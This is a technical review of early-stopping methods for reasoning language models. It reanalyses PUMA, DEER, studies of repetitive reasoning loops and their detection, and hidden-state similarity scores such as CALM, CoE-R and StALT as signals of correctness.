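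| Chunk | Content | Similarity to the previous chunk | Trial answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 km at 60 km/h takes 2.5 hours | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 hours is 150 minutes | 0.22 | – | – |
| 3 | With the 20-minute stop, that makes 170 minutes | 0.19 | – | – |
| 4 | Driving takes 150 minutes and the stop 20, so 170 in total | 0.48 | 170 | 0.99 |
| 5 | The whole trip therefore takes 170 minutes | 0.41 | 170 | 0.97 |

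PUMA takes its first trial answer at chunk 4, where the confidence passes the first check. At chunk 5 the answer is the same and the confidence is above the required 0.96, so PUMA ends the trace with the answer 170. A rule that took a trial answer after every chunk might have stopped at chunk 2 with the answer 150.

But the model could also have restated chunk 2 twice before it turned to the 20-minute stop. PUMA would then have flagged both restatements, and if the trial answer had been 150 each time with a confidence of 0.99, all three checks would have passed. The trace would have ended with the wrong answer before the model accounted for the 20-minute stop.

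Some traces keep repeating without ever passing the checks. For these, PUMA has a fallback called the Loop Breaker, which can end a trace once it has more than 50 chunks. It does so after a set number of redundant chunks in a row, if the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8. The required number of redundant chunks was four for one model, three for another and one for two others.

### What redundancy adds to the answer checks

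Min and colleagues tested PUMA on five models and five benchmarks, four in mathematics and related problem-solving and one in science. On average, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens than full traces, with savings of 20.1 to 35.6% depending on the model. Average accuracy rose from 67.6% to 68.3%. DEER, which stops on confidence alone, saved 6.8% of tokens and averaged 67.0% accuracy. One Llama-based model, whose science traces became four times as long with DEER, accounts for much of the gap in savings. Without that model, DEER saved 16.2% and PUMA 27.8%.

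PUMA's advantage in accuracy depends on how one averages the results. Min and colleagues weighted benchmarks by their number of problems when averaging token savings, but equally when averaging accuracy, although two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three more correct answers on the 2024 AIME account for 2.0 of the 2.2 points PUMA gained. If every problem counts equally, PUMA's accuracy across the five models is about 0.4 points below that of full traces, and DEER's is about 0.7 points above. Nguyen and colleagues found larger losses when they ran PUMA on some newer models.

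The gain in efficiency is clearer. PUMA answered questions 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.28 times as fast with the 14-billion-parameter one. DEER was slower than full reasoning with both models, even though it used fewer tokens, because it stopped so often to generate trial answers.

Removing parts of PUMA shows more directly what the redundancy test contributes.

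| Version | DeepSeek 7B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Trial answers per question | Qwen3 30B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Trial answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 58.0% | – | – | 81.7% | – | – |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% | 13.8 | 82.5% | 28.2% | 10.5 |
| No redundancy test | 56.1% | 46.0% | 45.7 | 78.6% | 42.9% | 45.1 |
| Answer checks only, no fallback | 58.3% | 37.3% | 55.3 | 77.6% | 42.8% | 45.1 |
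| No confidence or agreement check | 44.0% | 66.1% | 4.6 | 61.9% | 55.8% | 3.0 |

The redundancy test cut the number of trial answers by about 70% or more on both models, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. PUMA scored 1.9 points higher than the answer checks alone on the DeepSeek model. On the Qwen model, the version without the fallback scored 2.0 points lower, even though Min and colleagues say they had already turned the fallback off for that model. If it was off, the 2.0-point difference is chance, and the 1.9-point gain could be chance too.

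The gap on the Qwen model was a more convincing 4.9 points, but the answer checks alone also stopped much earlier. A stricter confidence threshold might have closed some of the gap. Mo and colleagues had good results with DEER at a threshold of 0.995, whereas Min and colleagues went no higher than 0.97 when they varied the threshold for confidence alone.

The last row shows more clearly that redundancy alone is a poor reason to accept an answer. When PUMA stopped on redundancy without checking confidence or agreement, accuracy fell 14 points below that of full traces on one model and 20 points on the other. Redundancy was still useful for deciding when to take a trial answer.

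### Three reasons to repeat

Sometimes a model restates a result because it has verified it. *ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence by appending words such as "So I'm" to a trace and summing the probabilities of continuations that express certainty. The score was low when the model first reached an answer, rose sharply after one re-check and kept rising, to an average of 0.93 at the fifth. Re-checking could be resolving the model's uncertainty, but it could also be that writing an answer again makes the model more certain of it whether or not it is right. If the second explanation is correct, PUMA's confidence check is not fully independent of its redundancy test.

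A model may also be repeating an error. Two chunks that both conclude "150 minutes" can be as similar to each other as two that both conclude "170 minutes", so their cosine similarity doesn't show which answer is right. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, writes that pruning by similarity "does not directly link to accuracy". Guo's experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured the similarity between the correct answer and the question plus the reasoning so far, not the similarity between reasoning steps. On problems from the MATH dataset, this similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on and barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. PUMA's losses without its answer checks are better evidence for Guo's claim.

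The remaining possibility is that the model repeats itself because it has no new approach to try. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and found that its traces on hard problems fell into two groups. Of the traces that ended in under 2,000 tokens, 88% were correct, compared with 0.6% of those that ran for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

Lee and colleagues also counted how often traces recomputed the same values, since a long trace isn't necessarily repetitive. They sorted 960 traces from the 2024 AIME into five groups by length. In every group except the longest, wrong traces recomputed values at 1.5 to 3 times the rate of right ones. In the shortest group, the rates were 14.6 per 100 words for wrong traces and 4.9 for right ones. This comparison controls for length but not difficulty, and there were only 30 problems, so some of the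 difference may come from a few problems that are harder and require more arithmetic.

The traces PUMA stopped early show the same split. Among those that passed the answer checks, 69 to 72% had the right answer both at PUMA's stop and after the full trace. When the fallback ended a trace, both answers were wrong 53 to 68% of the time. Stopping such a trace is sensible because more reasoning would rarely have helped, and for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the fallback provided more than a third of PUMA's saving. But these answers deserve less trust than usual, especially if the model was stuck in a loop, because looping can itself raise confidence.

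## Why does a model stuck in a loop look certain?

Some traces never reach a conclusion because the model falls into a loop, repeating the same text or reasoning without progress, often until it hits the token limit. In a trace from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a model looking for sets of three digits that add up to 17 ends by checking 7 + 6 + 4 and 7 + 5 + 5 over and over. Inside such a loop, the next token is easy to predict, each chunk restates an earlier one, and the hidden states barely differ from one cycle to the next. Entropy, repetition and hidden-state similarity therefore all look as they might if the model had settled on an answer. Their agreement adds little evidence, because all three result from the model copying its own recent text.

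### Inside a loop

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as working out a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four require keeping track of many steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Duan and colleagues call it a numerical loop when a repeating string of digits runs for more than 500 tokens, and a statement loop when the same sentences keep recurring.

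The closest analysis covered Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Token entropy went up and down irregularly during normal reasoning. When the text began to repeat, entropy fell towards zero and the probability of the top token rose sharply. The hidden states of the same token, such as the "But" that opens a sentence, also became more alike with each cycle. Their cosine similarity rose until it was close to 1, and the distance between them almost vanished.

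By the tenth cycle, the model computes its state for "But" from nearly the same recent text as in the ninth, so we would expect the two vectors to be similar. The high cosine similarity, which Duan and colleagues call a collapse of the internal state, is therefore mostly a sign that the text is repeating.

The reasoning starts to repeat before the wording does. Duan and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 clusters. In the traces they plotted, the model was already cycling through a few clusters while its sentences still differed in wording. Many of these sentences expressed doubt, such as "Wait, let me think differently." A program that looks for identical text will therefore detect the loop late. One that compares meaning, as PUMA does, could detect it earlier, but it would have to distinguish this kind of repetition from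 a model re-checking a finished result.

Trial answers probably become more stable too. Two trial answers taken at the same point in successive cycles of the loop follow nearly the same recent text, so the model is likely to give the same answer with similar confidence. Duan and colleagues did not measure this.

A loop also distorts any average over the whole trace. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of uncertain reasoning at 0.6 bits each, then 3,000 looped tokens at 0.01 bits. The mean is

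(1,000 × 0.6 + 3,000 × 0.01) / 4,000 = 630 / 4,000, or about 0.16 bits

In Sharma and Chopra's results for Qwen3, entropy averages 0.244 bits for correct answers and 0.447 bits for incorrect ones. This trace's average was above 0.447 bits before the loop, but including the loop brings it below 0.244. About 1,500 looped tokens would be enough to do this, and a model that loops until it reaches its token limit can write many times that number.

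### Why repeated text keeps repeating

Researchers knew about this effect before reasoning models existed. According to Pipis and colleagues, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention in 2020 to the repetitive text that models such as GPT-2 wrote when decoding favoured the most probable tokens. Holtzman's work and later studies, including *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu and colleagues, 2022), found that a model grows more confident in a repetition the longer the repetition continues. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as a low-entropy state that can reinforce itself.

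Pipis and colleagues found the same build-up in two AIME traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The probabilities looked fairly normal when the final loop began, and then the top probability rose towards 1. This seems more gradual than the sudden drop in entropy Duan and colleagues report. Both descriptions are based on a few plotted traces, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical.

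A looping model looks certain partly because of attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Duan and colleagues found that these weights were concentrated on the very first tokens and the most recent ones. Once a loop fills the recent text with copies, the prediction depends mostly on those copies. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provoked loops on purpose and also saw attention shift towards recently generated text as the loops developed.

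Training can produce the effect too, as Pipis and colleagues showed with a small model trained on walks through a graph. Each walk begins at a start node, moves to a hub with five branches and has to reach the end of one particular branch. From the hub, the training walks return to the start with a probability of 0.3. When the trained model went back and forth between the start and the hub, the probability it gave to returning stayed near 0.3, however long the loop had lasted. When one in 1,000 training examples was a walk that only went back and forth, the probability of returning rose towards 1 in most traces as the loop continued.

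Good prediction leads to this because each repeated cycle is evidence that the walk is looping. Going from the start to the hub and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in an ordinary walk and 1 in a looping walk, so each completed cycle multiplies the odds of a looping walk by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach about 2.5 to 1 after five cycles. An ideal predictor would then give another return a probability of 0.80, and after ten cycles more than 0.99. This high confidence is justified as a prediction about the text, but it has no bearing on whether the walk will ever reach its goal.

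### How a loop can start from uncertainty

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but not how they start. Pipis and colleagues call one cause risk aversion. At some points in a solution, the step that makes progress is hard to identify, while an easy step, such as restating a known fact, is always available.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case. There are *n* possible steps forward, and each is the right one in an equal share of situations. The model cannot tell these situations apart. In the training data, the right step follows with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. Let q₀ be the probability the model gives to the easy step, and q₁ to qₙ the probabilities it gives to the others. Training minimises the average loss

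L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

while the probabilities have to add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another cannot reduce the loss. This means that p/q₀ must equal (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) for every hard step, so each probability is proportional to its weight in the formula. Since the weights already add up to 1,

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and five steps that the model confuses, the easy step gets 0.30 and each of the others gets 0.70/5, or 0.14. The model gives progress a total probability of 0.70, but greedy decoding picks the easy step because it is the most likely single step. Greedy decoding missed the right answer in the same way in the Saint Basil's Cathedral example. Three confusable steps would be enough, since each would get only 0.23. If the easy step leads back to the same decision, greedy decoding will choose it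 again.

"Risk aversion" is a slightly misleading name, because the derivation doesn't involve weighing risks. The derivation shows that the model can be very uncertain when the loop begins. If one option has a probability of 0.30 and five others have 0.14 each, the entropy is 2.51 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six options.

Temperature matters so much for loops because it changes how often the model picks the most probable step. The easy step has a probability of 0.30 at a temperature of 1 and 0.90 at a temperature of 0.2, so the chance of choosing it five times in a row rises from 0.2% to 59%. But a higher temperature does not teach the model which step is right, and even at a temperature of 1 the right step has a probability of only 0.14. In a version of the graph task where the training walks sometimes tried wrong branches, the model averaged 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1,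 compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

One real trace fits this account. OpenThinker3-1.5B was working on an AIME problem in which twelve letters are paired at random into two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that only one of them contained a useful idea. When QwQ-32B, the larger model that had generated OpenThinker's training traces, continued from the same point, 34 of 50 continuations contained one. This shows that the smaller model rarely made progress from there, but it doesn't show that the model's probability was spread over confusable steps, as in the proposition. Pipis and colleagues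 acknowledge that they could not measure the probability of each possible step.

### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while choosing steps that move forward, if it makes the same error each time it starts over. Pipis and colleagues call these temporally correlated errors. They changed the graph task so that the training walks chose each of the five branches equally often and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give every branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by perhaps 0.05, but the errors persisted, and the same branch had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub.

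The second most probable branch was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never selects that branch, so the model is not just copying its earlier choices. Greedy decoding reached the goal in only 44% of the tests, while sampling reached it in about 99% at every temperature tested. Here too, the model was close to maximally uncertain at the hub, yet it kept taking the same path.

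One real example is an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly derived that the four digits in even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last of those digits aside but still required the other three to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It identified the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, then repeated the whole sequence about five more times. A program that measures redundancy would count each repeat as confirmation of the earlier passages.

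Continuing from the first contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, QwQ-32B corrected the mistake in all 50 samples, and the smaller model did so in 19. In the original trace, the smaller model also escaped eventually, but then got stuck on the sets of three digits that add up to 17. When QwQ-32B continued from that later point with greedy decoding, it got stuck in the same loop all five times. By then the trace contained a lot of confused reasoning, which may have been enough to get the stronger model stuck too.

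### How common loops are

Pipis and colleagues counted a trace as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 with greedy decoding, Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of traces at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% and QwQ-32B in 4%. Loops became less common as the temperature rose and were more common on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of traces for the hardest problems and 13% for the easiest.

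Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, looked only at failed traces on the 2025 AIME. They counted a loop when a model repeatedly resumed from a step it had already found to be wrong, even if the wording changed.

| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model | Failed traces that loop, greedy decoding | Failed traces that loop, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
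| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Duan and colleagues, by contrast, report no significant relation between model size and looping on LoopBench. These are some of their results, at a temperature of 0.6 for the open models and at default settings for the two commercial ones:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
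| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The disagreement about model size is smaller than it seems. Statement loops became less common as models got larger, in both the distilled Qwen models and Qwen3. But in Qwen3, numerical loops became more common, so the total stayed about the same.

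Some of the numerical loops may not be failures. One sample problem is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, that answer meets the definition of a numerical loop. Another sample problem is to find a path through a grid where none exists. Each move changes the sum of the coordinates by 1, so a path from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 must pass through a point with a sum of 3, and all of those points are obstacles. A model could still say that the task is impossible, but LoopBench is a stress test, and its rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use.

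Raising the temperature also reduced looping on LoopBench, though not always. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model looped on 92.1% of problems at a temperature of 0.1 and on 18.7% at 1.0. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%.

The strongest models Duan and colleagues tested rarely looped, even under this stress. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, each fell into statement loops on about 2 of the 700 problems. Neither looped on 30 AIME problems or 200 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA. With no loops in 230 questions, the true rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1.3%.

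Compression can make a small model loop often, even if it rarely did before. In *Right on Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied models whose weights were stored with only 2 or 3 bits each to save memory. At full precision, Qwen3-1.7B never failed a MATH-500 question because of endless repetition. After compression to 2 bits and retraining with one of three existing methods, it failed this way on 11.4 to 54.0% of the questions. An entropy threshold chosen for the full-precision model could therefore let through many looping answers from the compressed one.

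### Telling a loop from a conclusion

Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping and 50 normal traces and found that words such as "But" and "Wait" started sentences most often just before a statement loop began. Entropy tends to be high at these words because the model could go in several directions. If entropy falls suddenly after a burst of them, with no new result in between, the fall may reflect a loop rather than confidence. This pattern doesn't help identify numerical loops, which tend to start when a calculation itself produces repeating digits.

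Hidden states provide another clue. A simple linear classifier could tell states inside a statement loop from normal ones with 99.8% accuracy. To raise an alarm before the text repeats, Duan and colleagues gave each sentence a score x from this classifier and kept a running total:

S ← max(0, S + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. One unusual sentence raises S only briefly, while a series of them makes it grow. The program raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold, usually for three to five sentences in a row.

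Across eight models, the program caught 64 to 76% of statement loops before the text began to repeat, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised a false alarm on 24 to 34% of normal traces, a rate Duan and colleagues describe as low. Their test sets contained roughly as many loops as normal traces. In ordinary use, where loops are rarer, a much larger share of the alarms would be false. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 traces loop and the program performs as it did on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, catching 74% of loops and raising false alarms on 24% of normal traces. It would catch 37 loops and wrongly flag 228 normal traces, so only 14% of its alarms would be real.

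Zhang and colleagues also found early signs of looping, using a classifier based on attention patterns and the length of the text so far. In one group of traces, from questions that lacked necessary information, the estimated probability of unproductive reasoning passed 50% around token 450 on average, while repetition began around token 4,450. But they provoked their loops with special prompts and took normal traces from standard benchmarks, so the classifier may partly have detected the type of prompt. They note that spontaneous loops are relatively rare and hard to collect.

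Matching text is simpler, but it needs a strict threshold. When Pipis and colleagues lowered theirs to 10 repeats of a run of 10, the share of QwQ-32B's traces counted as looping rose from 4% to 49%. They read the extra traces flagged across their models and found nearly all of them harmless, for example because a solution kept reusing the same algebraic expression.

It also helps to check whether the model stated an answer before it began to loop. Forcing a trial answer can't show this, because the model will produce one whether or not it has found an answer. In the problem about two-letter words, the model was still repeating how a word is formed, so any answer it gave would have been close to a guess. Phi-4's reasoning models, by contrast, often found the answer, presented it and then endlessly repeated sentences about how they would present it. As a result, they looped more on easy problems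 than on hard ones. When a loop starts after the answer, ending the trace loses nothing, and the loop is no reason to distrust that answer.

Duan and colleagues tried to break loops by inserting "Conclude now and provide the answer." The 7-billion-parameter distilled model finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 80% of cases when they inserted this after three repetitions of a statement, and in 88% when they inserted it at the early alarm. They measured only whether the model stopped reasoning, not whether its answer was right.

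## What does similarity between hidden states reveal?

When a model loops, its hidden states become nearly identical because the text repeats. Hidden states can also be similar for other reasons, and the meaning of high similarity depends on which states one compares.

| States compared | What a high similarity suggests |
|---|---|
| One token at neighbouring layers | Further layers may not change the prediction |
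| Successive tokens in one trace | The model's state is changing little as it writes |
| Separate runs at the same step | The runs have read or written similar text |
| Several finished answers to one question | The answers end alike, and perhaps agree |

Each of these is a kind of stability or agreement. Experiments are needed to show whether it also predicts correctness, and their results differ between models. Sometimes the correlation is positive in one model and negative in another.

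### From one layer to the next

Each layer updates a token's hidden state by adding to what it receives from the layer below. If the updates become small, the remaining layers may have little to contribute, and a program could save time by skipping them. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built a system called CALM around this idea in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*. Unlike early exit in reasoning models, CALM stops partway through the layers for a single token, then goes on to the next token as usual.

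After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score and predicts the token at once if the score passes a threshold. One of the scores is hidden-state saturation, the cosine similarity between the token's state at layer i and its state at the layer before:

c = cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Another score, the softmax measure, is the gap between the two highest next-token probabilities computed from the state at layer i. The third comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the most probable token at that layer is the one the full model would choose.

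Schuster and colleagues tested the scores on an eight-layer model that summarised news, translated English into French and answered questions about a passage. For each score they looked for the lowest threshold that kept the output close to the full model's, with a statistical guarantee that held at least 95% of the time. A better score can meet this condition with fewer layers. At their stricter tolerance, the average numbers of layers per token were:

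| Score | Summaries | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax measure | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

Saturation saved no layers on summaries and almost none on translation. At a looser tolerance, it still used 7.97 layers for summaries, compared with 2.62 for the softmax measure. It did better on question answering, where it used only two layers, the minimum because it needs two states to compare. Saturation also takes much less computation than the softmax measure, which needs a calculation over the whole vocabulary after every layer, so it was slightly faster overall on question answering. But across the full range of thresholds, it often did worse than running every token through the same fixed number of layers.

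Two hidden states can have a high cosine similarity but lead to different predictions. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and the second decides between two candidate tokens. The model picks "Canberra" if it is positive and "Sydney" if it is negative. If a layer changes the state from (10, −1) to (10, 1), the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, so the state looks saturated even though the prediction has changed from "Sydney" to "Canberra". The softmax measure would have shown that the choice was close, because it applies the same map to the state that produces the prediction.

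Even a perfect saturation score would only predict agreement with the full model. Schuster and colleagues tested an ideal rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's. On summaries, it used 1.53 layers per token and lost almost no quality. But if the full model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, the ideal rule gives the same wrong answer at an earlier layer.

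CALM offers two guarantees. One limits how far the output may differ from the full model's, and the other limits how much worse it may score than the full model's when compared with reference answers written by people. An output can differ more from the full model's and still be closer to the reference. This happened with one news article, where CALM was run at two settings and the setting that skipped more layers produced such a summary. Both guarantees limit only the harm done by skipping layers, so an answer that meets them can still be wrong.

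### The path through the layers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, used the changes between layers to judge whole answers. At each layer, they average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens. The averages, from h₀ at the input to h_L at the last layer, form a path that they call the Chain-of-Embedding. Each step of the path has a length M, the straight-line distance between the two averages, and an angle A between them. The simpler of their two scores is

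CoE-R = (1/L) × Σ [M(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/M(h₀, h_L) − A(hₗ, hₗ₊₁)/A(h₀, h_L)]

where the sum runs over all L steps. Dividing by the distance from start to end turns the first term into a measure of detours. On a straight path, the step lengths add up to exactly the direct distance, and on a winding path they add up to more. The score is high when the path takes a long way round but turns little at each step.

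Qwen2-7B's correct answers had longer relative steps and smaller relative angles than its wrong ones in mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare the longer path to slow, deliberate human thinking, but this is only an analogy. The link between longer paths and correct answers is in tension with CALM, which treats little change between layers as a sign of confidence.

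The relation between CoE-R and correctness reverses in some models. Furuya and Tanimura (2026) retested CoE-R on MATH-500 in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*. For two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.73 and 0.68. For three Qwen3 reasoning models it was 0.37, 0.42 and 0.29, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

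A score with an AUROC of 0.29 still carries information, because reversing its ranking would give 0.71. But choosing the right direction requires answers already marked right or wrong, and CoE-R was attractive because it needed none. The type of model isn't a reliable guide either, since the score worked in its original direction for SmolLM3-3B, which is also a reasoning model (0.72). Averaging thousands of tokens of reasoning into one path may be part of the problem, though nobody has shown this.

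### From one token to the next

Furuya and Tanimura's own score keeps the tokens separate. They measure how far the hidden state h moves between successive tokens at the same layer, and between successive layers at the same token:

D_time(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)‖

D_layer(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l − 1)‖

Here t is the token's position, l is the layer and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The score, called StALT, averages D_time over the layers for each token, with the most weight on the layers where D_layer is largest, and then averages the results over all the tokens. In practice the weighting nearly selects a single layer for each token. For the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, giving all the weight to the layer with the largest D_layer left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places.

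They compared StALT with simpler scores, including the plain average of D_time, the average cosine similarity between successive tokens' states, and the number of tokens the model wrote, with fewer counting as better. These are the AUROCs on MATH-500:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StALT | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
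| Average distance between tokens | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average cosine between tokens | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Fewer tokens | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The direction of hidden states may carry more of the signal than Furuya and Tanimura conclude. They attribute the signal mainly to how far the states move, because cosine did much worse than distance on the reasoning models. But on GSM8K, the cosine between successive tokens had AUROCs of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models. With the sign reversed, these become 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, about the same as StALT's 0.82, 0.84 and 0.81. On MATH-500, reversed cosine reaches 0.64 to 0.67, which is weaker than StALT but still better than chance.

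Distance and cosine therefore give largely the same result on these models, with the hidden state changing more from one token to the next in correct traces. Treating steady hidden states as a sign of confidence would have favoured the wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, however, steadier states went with correct answers. Cosine between neighbouring layers was at chance on MATH-500 for the Qwen3 models, so reversing it would not help, but it reached 0.77 and 0.71 for the two models without reasoning training.

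Models tend to write less on problems they solve, so the number of tokens, like movement, can predict correctness, and counting them requires no access to the model. On mathematics, counting tokens did about as well as StALT for the Qwen3 models. For GPT-OSS, it did better on all five sets of questions, including GPQA-Diamond, where its AUROC was 0.77 and StALT's was 0.60. StALT measures more than length, since it still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B traces of similar length, but its practical gain over counting tokens is small.

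StALT might be more useful than token count for early exit, because the total count is only available once the trace ends. Computed on the first quarter of each trace, StALT had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for full traces. These results are encouraging, but the length of the first quarter is also unknown until the trace ends. A test after a fixed number of tokens would better match how a stopping rule works.

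Furuya and Tanimura interpret StALT as a trace of internal reasoning, and some of their evidence is consistent with this. Switching on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode raised the score on a set of mathematics problems, but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond, even though accuracy there improved substantially. They suggest that recalling facts dilutes the average. When they trained the model on worked solutions to the mathematics problems, StALT fell steadily while accuracy on those problems rose slightly. So a threshold chosen for one version of a model could fail on the next, even if the new version is better.

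### The same step in repeated runs

All the comparisons so far are within a single run. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared separate runs to find out when an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, settles on a course of action. Their agent, based on Llama 3.1 70B, answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several documents. At each step it wrote a thought, chose an action such as a search, and read the result.

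They gave the agent 100 questions and ran each one ten times at a temperature of 0.5. At a given step and layer, they took the hidden state at the last token the agent had written and computed

Sim = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where n is the number of runs and the sum covers every pair. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so Sim is the average of 45 cosines. They call high similarity of this kind representational commitment, because it could mean that the runs have settled on the same approach.

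The paper measured variation in the agent's behaviour by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean. If half the runs take 12 steps and half take 13, this ratio is about 0.04. If half take 5 and half take 25, it is about 0.7. The ratio is crude, since two runs of equal length can involve quite different actions, but a second measure based on the sequence of actions gave similar results.

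Mehta and Datta searched 55 combinations of step and layer and found that, at step 4 and layer 40, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs. The correlation was −0.35 over the 94 questions with enough data, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation between questions. The result remained significant after a correction for the search. They found no such relation in the first two steps.

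The relation came entirely from the easy questions, which asked for a yes-or-no comparison. The correlation was −0.57 for those questions and −0.02 for the hard ones, where an operator would most want a warning.

Similarity also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent answered correctly in at least 80% of runs with 21 that it mostly got wrong while giving the same answer in at least 60% of runs. The average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second. The two groups overlapped and the difference could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to trust the more similar runs. Similarity did not predict how often the runs gave the same answer either (the correlation was −0.13). At best, it reflects something about how the agent works towards an answer.

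The retrieved text may explain much of that. Runs that retrieve the same passages have nearly the same text to work from, so we would expect both their hidden states and their later behaviour to be alike. Mehta and Datta measured the overlap between the retrieved texts with a standard method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. This overlap had a correlation of −0.63 with variability, much stronger than that of hidden-state similarity. Once they controlled for overlap, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. On these questions, comparing the search results would have predicted the agent's behaviour better than comparing the hidden states.

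The correlation was still −0.31 after controlling only for which documents the runs had retrieved. The hidden states therefore carried information beyond the list of documents, but apparently not beyond the words in those documents.

In a prompting experiment, Mehta and Datta started all runs from the same context. At step 3, they gave each run an instruction to commit to one strategy, a neutral passage of the same length, or no added text.

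| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variability of step counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The neutral passage made the hidden states far more similar because it gave every run the same extra text, but behaviour became no steadier. The instruction to commit reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral passage, so its meaning had an effect. Compared with adding nothing, the reduction was 15% and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve. Mehta and Datta advise against using such an instruction in practice because it could commit the agent to a wrong interpretation.

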